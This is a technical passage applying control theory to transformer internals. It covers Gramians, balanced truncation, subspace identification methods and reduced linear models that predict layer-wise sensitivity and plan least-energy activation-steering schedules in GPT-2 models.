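Exact rank is too strict for a trained network, whose Hankel matrices will usually have full rank with many very small singular values. To find a useful small model, we need to know how strongly inputs reach each direction and how strongly outputs respond to it. Two matrices called Gramians measure this. The reachability Gramian P accumulates the effects of inputs from the first layer forward, and the observability Gramian Q accumulates the effects on outputs from the last layer backward:

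P(ℓ+1) = A(ℓ) P(ℓ) A(ℓ)ᵀ + B(ℓ) B(ℓ)ᵀ, starting from P = 0

Q(ℓ) = A(ℓ)ᵀ Q(ℓ+1) A(ℓ) + C(ℓ)ᵀ C(ℓ), starting from Q = CᵀC at the last layer

For a unit vector v, vᵀPv is the sum of the squared movements along v that unit inputs at the earlier layers cause. vᵀQv is the sum of the squared output changes from displacing the state by v.

The Hankel matrix factors as H = OR, with P = RRᵀ and Q = OᵀO. The squared singular values of H are the eigenvalues of RᵀOᵀOR, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as PQ. The Hankel singular values are therefore the square roots of the eigenvalues of PQ. A change of basis changes P and Q but not the Hankel singular values. These values do depend on the units of the inputs and outputs, so doubling every readout doubles them all.

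The example's 3-by-3 Hankel matrix has singular values of 4.10, 0.21 and 0, so a single state variable at this cut would capture most of the connection.

### Balanced truncation

Balanced truncation chooses coordinates in which P and Q are the same diagonal matrix, with the Hankel singular values on the diagonal, and drops the variables with the smallest values. It uses both matrices because ranking directions by P alone could remove one that moves little but has a large effect, and ranking them by Q alone could keep one that inputs hardly ever move. The singular value decomposition H = UΣVᵀ gives balanced coordinates directly if we set O = UΣ^½ and R = Σ^½Vᵀ. This is the usual numerical form of the Ho-Kalman procedure, and *Finite Sample Analysis of System Poles for Ho-Kalman Algorithm* (2025) notes that it returns a balanced model when the responses are exact. Oymak and Ozay (2018), in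 *Non-asymptotic Identification of LTI Systems from a Single Trajectory*, apply the same steps to responses estimated from data.

If we compress the state at only one cut, keeping r balanced variables and leaving every layer intact, the largest possible error is exactly the first dropped value, σ(r+1). In the example, with one variable kept, inputs whose squares sum to 1 produce an error of at most 0.21 in the three later readouts, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared errors.

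Error is harder to control when a small model runs through every step, because each step can add to it. For a stable time-invariant system, the classical bound on the total error is twice the sum of the dropped Hankel singular values, for inputs of total size 1.

To see where the factor of two comes from, drop one variable with value σ. Let x be the full state, and let z be the reduced state with a zero in the dropped place. Write e for the output error, u for the input, a for the next value of the dropped variable in the full model, and w for the value that the full equations would give it if they started from z. Let D be the diagonal matrix of Hankel singular values. For the difference d = x − z and the sum s = x + z, the Gramian equations imply at every step that

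next dᵀDd + σ(w² − 2aw) ≤ current dᵀDd − e²

next sᵀD⁻¹s + (w² + 2aw)/σ ≤ current sᵀD⁻¹s + 4u².

Multiply the second line by σ² and add it to the first, and the terms with 2aw cancel. Both models start from zero, so adding up all the steps gives

total of e² ≤ 4σ² × total of u².

The error is therefore at most 2σ times the size of the input. The shortened model still satisfies the inequalities the argument requires, so we can drop further variables one at a time and add up the errors.

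### Finite depth and growing directions

The classical theorem applies to systems that run forever. Its Gramians are infinite sums, such as P = BBᵀ + ABBᵀAᵀ + A²BBᵀ(A²)ᵀ + …, and its standard form assumes that every eigenvalue of A has magnitude less than 1. The four-coordinate example violates this assumption because its first coordinate never decays. With 16 inputs before the cut and 16 readouts after it, the two nonzero Hankel singular values are 16.3 and 1.07 instead of 4.10 and 0.21, and the larger one keeps growing with depth.

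For a finite network, the recursions for P(ℓ) and Q(ℓ) stop after a few dozen layers, so the Gramians exist whatever the eigenvalues are. The derivation of the error guarantee above still works for layer-varying matrices if the dropped singular value never rises from one layer to the next. If it does rise, the steps can no longer be summed in the same way.

Compressing each cut separately can fail because neighbouring Hankel matrices share most of their entries, so a good low-rank replacement for one may rule out a good replacement for the next. Van der Veen and Dewilde report a direct solution if we measure the error by the Hankel norm, which is the largest error at any single cut. This norm also suits the effective state dimension, the number of directions at a layer that are both reachable and observable above a stated tolerance. We can compute this dimension by counting the Hankel singular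 values above the tolerance, though choosing the tolerance is a separate problem.

Dhor and Chen adapt the classical bound to the inputs a transformer receives. The usual P weights all input directions equally, but attention writes vary more in some directions than in others. Dhor and Chen therefore replace BBᵀ with BG_uBᵀ, where G_u is the covariance matrix of the writes, and compute input-weighted Hankel singular values from the result. For inputs with this covariance, the error is again at most twice the sum of the dropped values.

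They estimate that the weighting multiplies the bound by roughly the square root of the inputs' effective rank divided by their dimension. For Qwen3-8B-Base, whose inputs have an effective rank of 10.8 in 4,096 dimensions, this factor is about 0.05. For the 64 input directions that their fitted model keeps, the same formula gives about 0.4, a much smaller improvement. The improvement also depends on B. If the state responds mainly to the strongest input directions, weighting the inputs changes little.

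The new bound still assumes that A is stable, but all three of Dhor and Chen's models have growing eigenvalues, which violate that assumption. They propose multiplying A by a constant small enough to make it stable and accepting a weaker bound. For Qwen3-8B-Base, whose largest growing eigenvalue is 1.291, the constant would have to be below 0.775. An effect that travels through ten layers would then shrink to less than 8% of its original size, and undoing the scaling could multiply the error by about 13.

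The theorem also doesn't match the network, because its infinite sums apply one layer's matrix repeatedly, while the real network applies that matrix once and then a different one at the next layer. Finite, layer-varying Gramians would remove both difficulties, but the simple error formula would be lost. The experiments measure the effective rank of the inputs, not the error of a truncated model, so how useful the bound is in practice remains an open question.

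### Gramians in trained networks

In *From Black-Box to White-Box*, Moon (2025) computes Gramians for small feedforward networks. He stacks all the hidden activations into one state vector and linearizes the network around one input. B is the Jacobian from the input to this stacked state, and C is the Jacobian from the last hidden layer to the output, with zeros for the earlier layers. The model has no A, so the Gramians are BBᵀ and CᵀC.

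It follows that Moon's Hankel singular values are the singular values of CB, the Jacobian of the whole network. His first network, with one input, four hidden neurons and one output, has only one nonzero value, 0.288, which is the size of the output's derivative with respect to the input. A network with two inputs, six hidden neurons and two outputs has values of 0.198 and 0.003, so one direction dominates. The strength of the connection also depends on the input. When Moon moved the second network's input to a region where the activation functions are nearly flat, the larger value fell from 0.198 to 0.060.

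Stacking the layers also distorts the importance scores that Moon assigns to neurons. In the first network, the top score goes to a neuron in the first hidden layer, although its entry in the observability Gramian is zero. This neuron affects the output only through the second layer, and a model without A leaves out that path. Separate Gramians for each layer would include it. When all inputs enter at the start and all outputs leave at the end, every cut between layers has the same Hankel matrix, which is the Jacobian of the whole network. The Hankel singular values would therefore be the same at every cut. They can differ only if inputs enter or outputs leave partway through, as with attention writes, injected vectors or probe readings.

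Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, arrived at a similar calculation by studying redundant parameters in neural networks. They wanted a basis for each layer that leaves out irrelevant directions and has few interactions between layers. At each layer, they find the principal components of the activations, drop those with almost no variance and rescale the rest to unit variance. They then compute Jacobians from this layer to the next over many data points and apply a singular value decomposition to the whole collection. This gives the new axes, and they drop any with a singular value near zero. The method works backward from the final layer and scales each axis by its singular value, which passes information about later effects to earlier layers.

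The activation covariance plays the part of P, since it shows which directions ordinary data move. The gradients play the part of Q. If we follow the scaling through the layers, the method amounts to

Q(ℓ) = average of J(ℓ)ᵀ Q(ℓ+1) J(ℓ),

where J(ℓ) is the Jacobian from one layer to the next. This is the observability recursion for outputs at the final layer, averaged over data. The squared singular values are the eigenvalues of the covariance times Q, just as the squared Hankel singular values are the eigenvalues of PQ. Bushnaq and colleagues also tried a version that uses gradients directly to the final layer and found similar results. In a linear network the two versions would be identical.

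The method worked fairly well on small models. In five one-layer transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113, Bushnaq and colleagues looked for features between attention and the MLP that had no apparent effect on later layers. They found 14 among the principal components and 3 in the new basis. In small image classifiers, the new basis had sparser interactions at every layer and concentrated the distinction between animals and vehicles in a single direction. Setting the activation along that direction to its average for the correct category raised one classifier's accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is good evidence that the classifier uses the direction to tell animals from vehicles.

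In the language model GPT-2 small, the new basis did only slightly better than principal components. Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80 to 95% of the interactions in either basis before the loss rose by 0.1. The first four directions in the new basis tracked a token's position in the text, but most of the others had no clear meaning. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the model represents more features than it has dimensions, in which case no choice of axes could separate them all.

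The state could have a low order even if its axes have no clear meaning, so these results don't rule that out. The averaging is a greater obstacle to counting state variables. If each of 400 prompts used two directions of its own, the averaged matrices could have full rank in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional stream, even though two state variables would be enough for any one prompt.

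## Estimating a state-space model from recorded activations

The Ho-Kalman procedure needs the exact response to each separate input, but engineers usually have one long, noisy record in which the effects of many inputs overlap. Subspace identification algorithms recover a state-space model from such a record without observing the state. By contrast, a single pass through a transformer gives a very short record and every layer follows a different rule, but the experimenter can record the entire state and repeat the pass at will.

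### From a record to a model

Suppose we have 1,700 readings of the heated room's heater power, outdoor temperature and air temperature, taken every five minutes, but none from the walls. For each moment, we stack the past hour's readings into a column of 36 numbers, 12 from each series. The next hour's 12 air temperatures form a second column, and its 24 inputs, heater power and outdoor temperature, form a third. Placing the columns for all moments side by side gives three wide matrices: Z for the past, Y for the future outputs and U for the future inputs.

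The next hour's temperatures depend partly on heating and weather still to come. To separate out this part, we fit

Y ≈ HZ + GU

by least squares and keep only H. He, Ziemann and colleagues (2025), in *Finite Sample Analysis of Open-loop Subspace Identification Methods*, write the result as

H = YΠZᵀ(ZΠZᵀ)⁻¹, with Π = I − Uᵀ(UUᵀ)⁻¹U.

Multiplying by Π is a projection that removes from Y and Z everything that a linear combination of the future inputs can reproduce.

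H is a 12-by-36 matrix that predicts the next hour from the past one. It resembles the Hankel matrix but uses past outputs as well as past inputs. Its rank should be close to two, the order of the room. Noise obscures the rank, so we take a singular value decomposition, keep the two largest singular values and split the result into H ≈ OL, where O is 12 by 2 and L is 2 by 36. The product LZ then gives the estimated state, which is two numbers for each moment. Any invertible mixture of the two temperatures would work equally well as the state, so these numbers are not in degrees.

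Ordinary regression of each estimated state on the state and inputs five minutes earlier then gives A and B, and regressing each thermometer reading on the state at the same moment gives C. We can also get A from O alone. The rows of O are C, CA, CA² and so on, so A is the matrix that turns the first 11 rows into the last 11. He and colleagues report that nobody has settled which method gives the better model.

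The fit for H and G is flawed because it allows an input to affect earlier outputs. He and colleagues therefore analyse a variant called PARSIM, which fits each future output separately, using only the inputs that precede it. This restriction makes the estimate of H less variable, and it also suits a network's layers.

### N4SID, MOESP and canonical variate analysis

The three best-known subspace methods are N4SID (numerical algorithms for subspace state space system identification), MOESP (multivariable output-error state space) and CVA (canonical variate analysis). They differ mainly in how they rescale H before the singular value decomposition.

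| Method | Weight on a combination of past readings | Weight on a combination of future outputs |
|---|---|---|
| N4SID | How much it varies in the data | None |
| MOESP | How much it varies once the effect of future inputs is gone | None |
| CVA | Same as MOESP | Scaled so that every combination has the same variance once the effect of future inputs is gone |

Van Overschee and De Moor (1995), in *A Unifying Theorem for Three Subspace System Identification Algorithms*, proved that all three methods find the order from the same matrix, HZ, but weight it differently. With unlimited data from a linear system, HZ has as many nonzero singular values as the system has state variables, and the weights do not change this number. If the data are finite or the system is nonlinear, all the singular values are nonzero, and the weights affect which directions the model keeps. According to KTH's lecture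 slides *System Estimation Methods III*, the weight on future outputs matters only when there is noise. For recorded activations, the linear model's error takes the place of noise.

The choice of weighting could matter a good deal in a residual stream, because vectors grow with depth and N4SID and MOESP would therefore favour readouts from late layers. CVA removes this difference in scale, and its singular values are correlations between 0 and 1, which makes them easy to compare across layers. However, CVA gives as much weight to a readout direction that barely varies as to one that dominates the activations.

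He and colleagues compared the weights on a simulated system with one state variable. MOESP's weights needed fewer samples than CVA's to separate the true singular values from those due to noise, but gave less accurate eigenvalue estimates. They conclude that the best choice of weights remains an open question.

### Many runs in place of one long record

A single forward pass cannot fill the columns the way the room's record does, because a 36-layer network has only 25 windows of 12 consecutive layers, and each window covers different layers. *GREAT* (2024), which presents an algorithm for tracking changing systems, explains the problem geometrically. The possible input-output sequences of a given length form a subspace that is fixed if the linear system is time-invariant but moves if the system varies with time.

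Neighbouring layers seem to differ considerably. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) split each layer Jacobian into the identity (the copied stream) and a remainder. They found that the leading directions of adjacent layers are about as unrelated as random ones, except in the middle layers of the trained open model OLMo, where the alignment of the remainders peaked at 3.8 times the baseline.

The solution is to fill the columns with different runs at the same layer. *Learning the Dynamics of Autonomous Linear Systems From Multiple Trajectories* (2022) does this for a time-invariant system that restarts from a random state before each run. Verhaegen and Yu (1995), in *A Class of Subspace Model Identification Algorithms*, extended MOESP to time-varying systems that change in the same way during every run. This work has been applied to human joints, though a person cannot repeat a movement exactly.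 Transformers fit this condition better because each layer uses the same weights in every run.

We still have to decide which runs to combine. Runs on slightly perturbed versions of one prompt have nearly the same layer Jacobians, so they nearly satisfy Verhaegen and Yu's condition. Runs on different prompts use the same weights but have different Jacobians, so combining them gives an average linear model.

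### Layer maps from neighbouring cuts

*System Identification* (Majji, 2009) develops in detail the time-varying eigensystem realization algorithm, which extends the Ho-Kalman procedure to systems that change at every step. The algorithm first requires the response of each later output to each earlier input. *A Separation-based Approach to Data-based Control for Large-Scale Partially Observed Systems* (2017) obtains these responses by running many noise-free simulations in parallel, each with small changes around one reference trajectory. We can do the same with a transformer, using the unaltered forward pass as the reference. We add a small vector at one layer, record the readouts at all later layers, and repeat the run with the vector's sign reversed, as Nettasinghe and Joseph did for a single final score.

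These responses fill the Hankel matrices for all the cuts. At each cut ℓ, a singular value decomposition gives H(ℓ) = O(ℓ)R(ℓ), where R(ℓ) maps earlier inputs to the state and O(ℓ) maps the state to later readouts. Deleting the first readout layer from O(ℓ) leaves a matrix that we can call O⁺(ℓ). Its readouts all come after the next cut, so

O⁺(ℓ) = O(ℓ+1) A(ℓ).

Solving this by least squares gives the map of layer ℓ. The first block of columns in R(ℓ+1) is B(ℓ), and the first block of rows in O(ℓ) is C(ℓ).

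In the earlier four-coordinate stream, suppose layer 5 clears the second coordinate and there is no injection at that layer. A unit added at layer 4 changes the readouts at the cuts before layers 5, 6 and 7 by 2, 1 and 1. A unit added at layer 3 changes them by 1.5, 1 and 1. The Hankel matrix just before layer 5 therefore has rows (2, 1.5), (1, 1) and (1, 1), and rank 2. Just after layer 5, the remaining readouts give rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), and rank 1. If we use the two injected amounts as the state before the layer, O(5) is the first matrix and O⁺(5) is its last two rows. If we take O(6) to be a column of two ones, then A(5) = (1, 1), a 1-by-2 matrix that replaces the two state variables with their sum. The method needs only the readouts to recover the layer's effect and the drop in order.

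The singular value decomposition produces new coordinates at each cut, so the eigenvalues of the separate A(ℓ) depend on arbitrary coordinate choices. Majji makes them comparable by using the effects on later outputs to convert every step to the coordinates of one reference step. The eigenvalues then no longer depend on those choices, but they generally differ from those of the original layer matrix.

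Near the first and last cuts, the Hankel matrices have too few rows or columns to reach the full order. This is a problem for Majji's algorithm, which assumes that the number of state variables is constant because it is constant in mechanical systems. *The impact of modeling approaches on controlling safety-critical, highly perturbed systems* (2025) explains that the algorithm therefore uses both responses to random inputs from a zero state and free responses from nonzero states. In a network, a smaller state near the ends is correct if we care only about the chosen injections and readouts. If changes to the prompt matter too, we can treat them as an extra input before the first layer.

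### The number of runs

With 36 layers, 32 injection directions per layer and two signs, the experiment takes 36 × 32 × 2 = 2,304 perturbed runs per prompt. If the injections are at the last token and the context stays frozen, each run recomputes only that token's vector from the injection layer onward. All the runs for one prompt then take roughly as much compute as generating 1,200 tokens, and 100 prompts take roughly as much as generating 120,000. Testing all 4,096 directions in a network of that width would take 294,912 runs per prompt, but any smaller set can miss directions that matter.

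When the weights are available and there are few readouts, backward passes require less computation than perturbed runs. One backward pass, the derivative calculation used in training, gives the effect on one readout of small additions in every direction at every earlier layer. With one readout per layer, 36 backward passes replace all 294,912 runs. Perturbed runs are still useful for measuring the effects of larger additions, which derivatives may not predict.

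If the order is low, we can also save runs by adding random vectors at all layers at once. In *An Information-State Based Approach to Linear Time Varying System Identification and Control*, Gul Mohamed, Goyal and colleagues (2022) predict each output from the outputs and inputs of the previous q steps, with separate regression coefficients for each step. These past values serve as the state, so we don't need to decompose a Hankel matrix or match coordinates, and the runs can start from any state. With 32 readouts and 32 injection directions per layer, a window of two layers gives 128 coefficients per readout. Slightly more than 128 runs would be enough for every layer with two layers of history.

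So few runs are enough only if the order is at most 64, the number of readouts in the window, and every relevant direction affects the readouts within those two layers. A direction that first affects the readouts ten layers later would need a longer window and more runs. The resulting state also has 96 variables, even if the minimal order is much lower.

Gul Mohamed and colleagues calculate the order by subtracting the number of stacked input values from the rank of the stacked past data. For the four-coordinate stream without the clearing layer, four past readouts and four past inputs give a rank of 6 if every run starts from zero, so the order is 2. If the runs start from random states, the rank rises to 7 and the order to 3, because the fourth coordinate varies and affects the readouts although no input reaches it. In a transformer, varying the prompt can likewise give a different order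 from injecting vectors, even for the same readouts.

### When the state is already recorded

Subspace algorithms are complicated because the state is usually hidden. In *On the ill-conditioning of subspace identification with inputs*, Chiuso and Picci (2004) start from the fact that least squares would be enough if we had the states as well as the inputs and outputs. They add, "In practice the state trajectory is not given to us." With an open transformer, we can record the states by saving the residual stream at every layer, then either estimate each layer's matrices by direct regression or calculate its Jacobian at a particular activation. With a 4,096-dimensional stream and attention writes of the same size, the regression needs at least 8,192 tokens, which is a modest amount of text.

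The remaining task is to reduce the state to a few directions that preserve the connection between the chosen inputs and outputs. Gramians and balanced truncation do this directly. Applying N4SID to complete activation vectors would add error by estimating a state that we already have.

This may be why, as of December 2026, no one seems to have published results from running N4SID or MOESP across a language model's layers. The closest work, *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* and the paper by Dhor and Chen, starts from recorded activation vectors.

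Subspace methods become useful again when only certain readouts matter. Suppose we inject inputs along 32 directions at each layer of a 36-layer network and record one probe score per layer. The Hankel matrix at the middle cut has 18 rows and 576 columns, so finding its leading directions takes very little computation. A chain of full 4,096-by-4,096 layer matrices would have about 600 million entries, most of them irrelevant to the score.

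Subspace algorithms are also useful when only the readouts have been saved. Saving the complete residual stream of a 32-layer model with 4,096 dimensions takes 131,072 numbers per token, compared with 640 for 20 probe scores per layer. Scores from earlier layers may contain information about the hidden state that the latest scores lack, and a subspace algorithm can recover part of it.

A third use is to check whether a recorded vector is a state. By Chiuso and Picci's definition, the past should not improve a prediction once we know the present state and input. We could test this by predicting x(ℓ+1) from x(ℓ) and the attention write, then seeing whether adding x(ℓ−1) reduces the error on new data. If it does, either the model omits a relevant input or x(ℓ−1) is a proxy for a nonlinear effect. Comparing the result with a nonlinear fit would help distinguish these explanations.

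### How much data is enough

Classical theory describes the error of subspace methods as the amount of data grows without limit. He and colleagues derive bounds for finite records, which have the form

error ∝ (1 / signal-to-noise ratio) × √((d + log(1/δ)) / N),

where d is the number of values in the regression, N is the number of samples and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. The number of samples must first exceed a threshold that also grows with d. After that, four times as much data halves the bound.

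The singular value decomposition imposes a second requirement. In He and colleagues' theorem, the error in the weighted H must be at most a quarter of the smallest singular value that belongs to the true system. Because this error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, estimating weak state directions from noisy readouts takes much more data, about a hundred times as much for a singular value ten times smaller.

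Choosing the length of the past window involves a compromise, because a longer window captures more of the past's influence but adds coefficients to estimate. He et al. simulated their one-variable system 100 times for each setting, with between 500 and 2,500 samples and windows of up to 30 steps. For each sample size, an intermediate window gave the smallest eigenvalue error, and the best length tended to grow with the amount of data. An injection experiment can avoid this compromise by extending the window back to the first layer, because nothing has disturbed the network before that. However, the regression is then large. With 32 inputs and 32 readouts per layer, a cut after layer 18 of 36 gives up to 1,728 coefficients per readout.

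These guarantees do not apply directly to transformers. They assume one stable set of matrices, random noise, and random inputs that are independent of the noise. More runs would not remove the structural error from nonlinearity.

Even a large sample can give poor estimates if it is ill-conditioned, meaning that small errors in the data cause large errors in the model. Chiuso and Picci trace ill-conditioning to two causes. The state and the future inputs may be nearly parallel, so that the regression cannot separate their effects, or the inputs may vary too little in some directions. Both problems can arise with attention writes, as Dhor and Chen's measurements showed.

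Switching algorithms would help only to a limited extent. Chiuso and Picci found that the original N4SID is generally worse conditioned than a later "robust" version, which gives the same A and C as a common form of MOESP. They also say that little can be done about weakly varying inputs if the data must come from normal operation. Injecting independent random vectors addresses both causes, but the model then describes the response to these injections.

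### Looped transformers

A looped transformer passes its data through the same block of layers repeatedly. If we count each loop as one time step, the same nonlinear rule applies at every step, so a looped transformer is the closest any transformer comes to the time-invariant systems in textbooks. Running more loops also lengthens the recorded sequence. To study the layers inside the block separately, we can treat the network as a periodic system, a case that Verhaegen and Yu cover. A block of four layers has period four, and each loop adds one sample per layer.

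*Parcae* (2026), which studies how looped language models scale, writes the update in a form close to a state-space model:

h(t) = A h(t−1) + B e + R(h(t−1), e)

Here h(t) is the state after loop t, e is the encoded prompt, which enters again at every loop, and R is the nonlinear contribution of the transformer block. Some earlier designs added the prompt to the state, which makes A the identity. Without R, such a model would add another copy of e at every loop, and its state would never converge. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) describes how Parcae addresses this by limiting the size of A, which is diagonal, and applying normalization in the layers before the loop.

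Small changes in the state pass through R as well as A, so an identification experiment would measure the A in this equation plus the Jacobian of R. The loop can therefore be unstable even when A is stable.

*Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) examines the complete Jacobian at a fixed point, a state that the loop leaves unchanged, for models that receive the prompt only at the start. If the Jacobian's largest eigenvalue magnitude is below 1, the influence of the starting state, and therefore of the prompt, eventually decays exponentially. At 0.8, for example, about 0.1% would remain after 30 loops, up to a constant factor. Feeding the prompt in at every loop avoids this, because a stable linear loop h ← Ah + Be, where e represents the prompt, converges to (I − A)⁻¹Be, which still depends on e.

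The long-run behaviour may be the wrong thing to identify. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* finds loops that can amplify some changes before those changes die away, even though all the eigenvalues of their Jacobians are below 1 in magnitude. This can happen when the Jacobian is non-normal, meaning its eigenvectors are not mutually orthogonal. One of the paper's trained models computes the answer during this transient phase and loses it by the time the loop reaches its fixed point.

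For such a model, a record of several hundred loops would meet the textbook requirement for length, but most of those loops would come after the answer had disappeared. The Jacobian also depends on the state, which keeps changing until it nears the fixed point, so the Jacobian is constant only there. To capture the computation, an experimenter would need many short runs through the early loops and a separate matrix for each loop, as with the layers of an ordinary transformer.

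## Reduced linear models around a single prompt

When the weights are available, we can calculate the layer maps for a given prompt instead of estimating them from recorded data, and then reduce them to a model with a few state variables. In March 2026, Nettasinghe and Joseph did this for three sizes of GPT-2. Their 32-variable model predicts almost perfectly how sensitive the largest of the three is to small additions at each layer. But the additions were so small that the test mainly checks derivatives, which a single backward pass would give exactly.

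### From layer Jacobians to 32 state variables

At each layer, Nettasinghe and Joseph take the difference in average activations between two classes of text, called the concept vector, and scale it to length 1 to get the concept direction v(ℓ). The final concept score is the component of the last layer's activation vector along that layer's concept direction.

Next they linearize the network around one prompt, with the other tokens frozen. If we add u(ℓ) times v(ℓ) before layer ℓ, the departure δ from the normal path follows

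δ(ℓ+1) ≈ A(ℓ) (δ(ℓ) + u(ℓ) v(ℓ)),

where A(ℓ) is the layer Jacobian for that prompt. In GPT-2-large this matrix has 1,280 × 1,280 entries, but the method never needs all of them. It uses Jacobian-vector products, which give A(ℓ) times one chosen vector. In effect, one nudges the layer's input along that vector and records the change in its output per unit of nudge.

The reduction replaces δ with its components along 32 perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix P(ℓ). The first column is v(ℓ) itself, so an injection enters only the first reduced variable. With r(ℓ) = P(ℓ)ᵀδ(ℓ) and e₁ = (1, 0, …, 0), the small model is

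r(ℓ+1) ≈ Ā(ℓ) (r(ℓ) + u(ℓ) e₁), where Ā(ℓ) = P(ℓ+1)ᵀ A(ℓ) P(ℓ).

A Krylov procedure supplies the other 31 directions. For a system with fixed matrices, the Krylov subspace is the span of the reachable directions B, AB, A²B, .... The counterpart over depth follows an injected vector through each layer's Jacobian in turn. Nettasinghe and Joseph average the Jacobians' effects over 128 prompts, carry the concept vectors forward through these averages, remove the part along the next concept direction and make the results perpendicular. This basis predicted better than one filled out with random directions, especially on the harder tasks. Accuracy improved as they added directions, then levelled off.

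Injecting one number per layer can reach at most 12 directions in the 12-layer GPT-2 and 36 in the 36-layer GPT-2-large. A 32-dimensional basis built for one prompt could therefore hold every reachable direction in the smallest model and nearly all of them in the largest. The actual basis is shared by all prompts, so much of the error probably comes from differences between the prompts' Jacobians.

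### Predicted and measured gains

The gain of a layer is the change in the final score per unit of concept vector added before that layer. The small model's predicted gain is the first component of the vector obtained by applying the remaining matrices to e₁. Nettasinghe and Joseph measure the gain in the full network with the paired runs described earlier, adding and subtracting 0.1 times the concept vector.

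The comparison covered ten two-class text tasks: four sets of reviews, four kinds of online comment (toxic, ironic, hateful and offensive), yes-or-no questions about a passage, and judgments of whether one sentence follows from another. Where the data allowed, each class had separate sets of 400 texts for the concept directions, 200 for the Jacobians and 200 for testing. The agreement figures below are averages over tasks and three random seeds. Spearman correlation measures how similarly the two sets of gains rank the layers, and Pearson correlation measures how nearly the two sets lie on a straight line when plotted against each other.

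| Model | Layers | Width | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 | 768 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2-medium | 24 | 1,024 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2-large | 36 | 1,280 | 0.995 | 0.997 |

In GPT-2-large, the gains rise almost steadily toward the last layers on some tasks and form a broad plateau on others. The reduced model reproduces both shapes. On a steadily rising profile, a Spearman correlation of 1 is weak evidence of agreement, because ranking the layers by number would also achieve it. The Pearson correlation and the results on less regular profiles are stronger evidence.

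The comparison is also between averages. Nettasinghe and Joseph predict a gain curve for each fitting prompt, average the curves, and compare the result with the average measured on the test prompts. This shows that the typical curve carries over to new texts, but not how well a model built around one prompt predicts that prompt's response, which someone using the model to plan an intervention would want to know.

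Nettasinghe and Joseph describe the improvement with size as a "scaling principle", but three models from one 2019 family are weak support for that, and the trend is not smooth. From GPT-2 to GPT-2-medium, the parameter count grows by a factor of about 2.9, and the Spearman correlation rises only from 0.77 to 0.81. From GPT-2-medium to GPT-2-large, the parameter count grows by a factor of 2.2, and the correlation rises to 0.995. Something about GPT-2-large may account for the jump. Testing GPT-2-XL, the largest model in the family, would have been an obvious check. The improvement was less regular on individual tasks because some were already highly predictable in the smaller models.

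### The least energy for a given effect

The gains also show how to divide an intervention among layers. Let h be the list of gains and u the list of injected amounts. For small injections, the final score changes by h·u. Nettasinghe and Joseph define the energy as the sum of the squared amounts, ‖u‖², and look for the u with the lowest energy that changes the score by a chosen amount Δ.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (h·u)² is at most ‖h‖²‖u‖². Since h·u has to equal Δ, the energy must be at least Δ²/‖h‖². Equality holds only when u is a multiple of h, which gives

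u* = Δ h / ‖h‖².

Each layer therefore receives an amount proportional to its gain. Suppose four layers have gains of 0, 1, 2 and 0, and we want to raise the score by 1. The best amounts are 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0, with an energy of 0.2. Adding the same amount at every layer would require 1/3 each, with an energy of 0.44, about 2.2 times as much.

In GPT-2-large, the calculated schedule used the least energy, or tied for the least, on every task and target. Equal injections at all layers generally required about two to five times as much energy, and injecting only at the last layer often required about ten times as much. Nettasinghe and Joseph used the small model only to set the proportions between layers. They then scaled the schedule up or down in the full network until the score reached its target, so an error in the predicted overall size would not have hurt the method's results.

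The saving over equal injections depends only on how uneven the gains are. In the linear model, the ratio of the two energies is

L Σh² / (Σh)² = 1 + (standard deviation of the gains / their mean)²,

where L is the number of layers. A ratio between two and five means that the standard deviation is between one and two times the mean. Any method that finds the gains accurately would achieve the same saving, including a layer sweep, which simply measures the effect of an injection at each layer in turn. For GPT-2-large, a sweep with both signs takes 72 partial runs per prompt, or about 1,300 passes through a single layer. The small model takes 1,152 Jacobian-vector products, so it is no cheaper. One backward pass from the final score gives the exact derivatives with less computation than either. The 32-variable model would have more to offer if there were many outputs or several injection directions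 per layer, but the experiments did not include such cases.

Single-layer schedules are at a disadvantage under this definition of energy, because dividing a push equally among n equally sensitive layers cuts the energy by a factor of n. In a 36-layer network, injecting at one layer uses less energy than equal injections at every layer only if that layer's gain is more than six times the average. The study tested early, middle, last and random single layers, but not the most sensitive one, so it does not show how much less energy the schedule uses than an injection at that layer.

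The definition also counts an addition of 0.1 the same at every layer, even though the residual vectors grow. In GPT-2-XL, their length increases by about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, according to *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (2023). This compounds to a factor of 4.9, so the same addition is a much smaller relative change at layer 41. If we measure each injection relative to the vector's length n(ℓ), the best amounts become proportional to n(ℓ)² h(ℓ) instead of h(ℓ), which raises the weight of layer 41 relative to layer 5 by a factor of about 24.

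There is some evidence that relative size is the better measure of how much an injection damages a model. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered seven behaviours in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and checked how well the steered models still predicted ordinary Wikipedia text. Across 56 settings, the damage rose with the injection's size relative to the typical residual vector (rank correlation 0.82).

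### How small the test injections were

The concept vectors have length 1, so the main test moved the residual stream by 0.1. Nettasinghe and Joseph also tried distances from 0.01 to 0.5, and the agreement stayed high. For comparison, two activations from different texts are typically about 50 apart near the start of GPT-2 small, according to Stefan's *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024), an interim report from the safety organization Apollo Research. If distances in GPT-2-large are similar, the main test moved the stream 0.2% of the way from one text to another, and the largest test moved it 1%.

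People who steer models use much larger additions. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) gives a typical length of about 50 for unquantized models at the layer it steers and uses additions of 9 to 14% of the vector's length. Raj uses 20% when comparing the effects of different behaviour vectors, and *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tries every strength from zero to the full length in steps of 10%. Even the smallest of these additions, at 9%, is around 45 times the relative size of the one in the main GPT-2 test. Absolute sizes are also hard to transfer between layers. In a two-billion-parameter model, *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found lengths of about 75 at one layer and 188 two layers later.

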